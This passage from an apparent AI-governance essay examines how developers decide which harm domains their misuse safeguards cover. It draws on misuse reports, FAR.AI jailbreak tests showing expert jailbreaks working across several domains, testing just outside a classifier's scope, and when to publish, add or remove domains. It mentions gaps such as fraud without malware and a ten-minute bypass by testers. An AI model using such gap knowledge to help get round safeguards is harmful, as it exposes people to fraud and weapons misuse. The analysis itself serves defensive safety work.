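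*Misuse reports* can reveal missing domains because they are based on what people actually do. The September report from Anthropic (2026) covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Only biological misuse matches a misuse threshold in the company's scaling policy. The other six don't necessarily deserve thresholds, but the company can score them as candidates. Anthropic began work on a new classifier after the data extortion case in 2025, which is some evidence that reported misuse leads to action. But these reports come too late for the first victims, and OpenAI notes that developers may need safeguards against new risks before any harm has occurred.

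*Failures in adjacent domains* may mean that protection is narrower than a developer thinks. In FAR.AI's test, Timm and colleagues found that jailbreaks assembled at random tended to be universal in only one domain, while many of those built by an expert were universal in three or more. A developer that fixed a skilled attacker's jailbreak only in the domain where it first appeared could therefore leave it working in several others. This is a reason to check adjacent domains whenever someone jailbreaks a model in a listed one.

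*False-positive data* can justify narrowing a safeguard's scope as well as extending protection to a new domain. Anthropic's August rewrite of its biology rules narrowed their scope, but without recall figures it is weak evidence for this trigger.

*Rival models catching up* is the most contentious trigger, because it mostly loosens protection. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in a tracked area if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do, but its framework doesn't promise to remain more protective than their developers.

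Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic fears that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. If an argument about rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

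A competitor's safeguards can also lead a company to strengthen its own. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better against a prioritized risk and no more costly to build. Such a rule could be useful in chemistry and explosives, where FAR.AI found that some developers' models resisted common attacks and others didn't. It wouldn't apply to fraud unless a company first made fraud a priority.

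### Testing just outside the boundary

Testing harms just outside a classifier's scope is probably the best way to learn whether the scope is too narrow. These might include chemical weapons for a biology classifier, and crypto wallet theft or scams without malware for Anthropic's cyber classifiers. Ideally, the tester would attack the same model with the classifier on and off. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5 came close to this.

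Regular tests of this kind don't have to depend on scarce experts. In FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in nearly the same domains. The rank correlation across the ten model-domain combinations was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A cheap automated test could therefore help a developer decide which domains its experts should test. However, both kinds of attack drew on the same pool of techniques, so an attacker with entirely new methods might find different weak points.

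A second type of test measures changes in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final answer, and used an automatic labeller to find answers that broke its rules. OpenAI predicted about the same overall rate of violations as for GPT-5.5. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and prohibited mental health answers fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes passed the company's statistical test, which was fairly lenient and did not correct for the number of categories.

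This is useful evidence because OpenAI made its cyber safeguards much stricter in the same release. It shows little sign that other harms became much more common in ordinary conversations as a result. But the method replays what users have already asked, so it would miss a new type of fraud or a jailbreak that nobody had tried. OpenAI also applied the method to the model's answers without the surrounding safeguards.

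### Publishing the scope and setting a date

A list is easier to criticize when its boundaries are public. Outsiders know that Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier learned to let phishing through, and that its later cyber classifiers exclude fraud without malware, only because the company published those rules. Publishing exclusions tells attackers where protection may be thin, but this is a limited objection because they can also find out by trying, and UK testers needed only ten minutes to get past the weaker protections of one model. The objection would be stronger if a developer published exact thresholds or examples of requests that get through.

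For each exclusion, developers should also state which other safeguard, if any, covers the harm. Anthropic's list of cyber exclusions does not include this information. Nobody has tested whether publishing exclusions leads developers to close gaps sooner.

Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. OpenAI promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework every year, but promises only a "periodic" review of its Tracked Categories. Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Anthropic expects the set of covered risks to need changes too, but sets no date for them.

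A yearly review makes more sense as a backstop than as the main way of updating a list, because a year is a long time at the current pace of change. Anthropic published nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and it changed the scope of Fable 5's biology classifier after two months. The advantage of a yearly review over the triggers is that it happens even without a dramatic event, when companies are most likely to overlook a slowly growing harm.

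A list set in law is harder to revise. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to add a domain, whereas the EU Code requires developers to look for other risks, so they can add a domain at any time. The drawback is that this leaves the first judgement to the developer, which has to pay to address any risk it finds.

### Grounds for removing a domain

Lists tend to grow, because removing a domain invites blame if something later goes wrong. But keeping a domain that no longer meets the criteria takes up testing time and may cause needless false positives. Some companies have removed or downgraded entries anyway, as OpenAI did with persuasion and nuclear weapons. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had come to believe that its original threshold was too low to require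 them.

A domain can stay protected after it is removed from a list. OpenAI kept training its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and kept testing those refusals. In July 2026, more than a year after the downgrade, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was universal for radiological and nuclear weapons. This is encouraging, but there is no earlier test to compare it with.

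Before removing a domain, a developer should say which criterion it no longer meets and which team or safeguard will handle the remaining risk. After removing it, the developer should repeat its attack tests so that it can restore the domain if protection falls. OpenAI did the first two for persuasion, at least in outline, but no one has published a before-and-after test for any domain that a company has removed.

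A competitor's weaker safeguards are a poor reason to remove a domain from the list. They may make a company's own block less useful for now, but the danger remains, and the competitor may later improve its safeguards. The company can instead reduce the block and keep the domain on the list, which is roughly what OpenAI's rule permits. This preserves the testing and makes the change easier to reverse.

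### A minimum level of protection in every domain

Another approach is to require a basic level of protection in every domain, whether or not it is on the list. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets such a minimum for five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that it is hard to say how much robustness is enough, but much easier to say how much is too little. The same reasoning applies to fraud or stalking, though the standard would need new test requests for each.

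The case for a minimum level of protection holds even without displacement, since weak protection helps existing fraudsters. A minimum would also reduce the damage from mistakes in the list, because a domain the developer wrongly left out would still have some protection. It need not require a new classifier for each harm. GPT-6 Astra resisted most jailbreaks involving violence without a dedicated monitor, which suggests that training the model itself can provide much of the minimum. It is unknown whether such training works for disguised fraud.

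The argument against requiring minimum safeguards in every domain is that specialists and computing power are limited, so work on scam letters leaves less for work on pathogens. OpenAI gives a version of this argument for its high severity bar, which it chose so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic likewise says that it keeps its scaling policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and leaves other concerns to other policies.

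How strong this reply is depends on how quickly extra effort stops paying off. Suppose a developer has ten teams, and each team assigned to a domain halves the harm that remains there. Without any protection, domain A would cause harm A and domain B would cause harm B. If all ten teams work on A, the total remaining harm is

A ÷ 1,024 + B.

Moving one team to B changes it to

A ÷ 512 + B ÷ 2.

Moving one of the ten teams from A to B reduces total harm whenever A is less than 512 times as harmful as B. If A is 20 times as harmful, the best split is seven teams on A and three on B. If A is 20,000 times as harmful, all ten should stay on A.

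Real teams don't halve harm exactly, and work in one domain sometimes helps in another. But the example shows why both sides can sound right. People who think of a pandemic that kills millions put the ratio in the thousands or higher, while those who doubt that a chatbot adds much to the risk of a pandemic put it far lower. The first team assigned to a neglected domain also does more good there than later teams would, which favours giving every harm a modest minimum of protection rather than equal protection.

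There is little direct evidence about how much concentrating on a few domains weakens safeguards in the others. Companies could gather it by recording staff moves like the one Anthropic made before launching Fable 5 and running the same tests in unlisted domains before and after each move.
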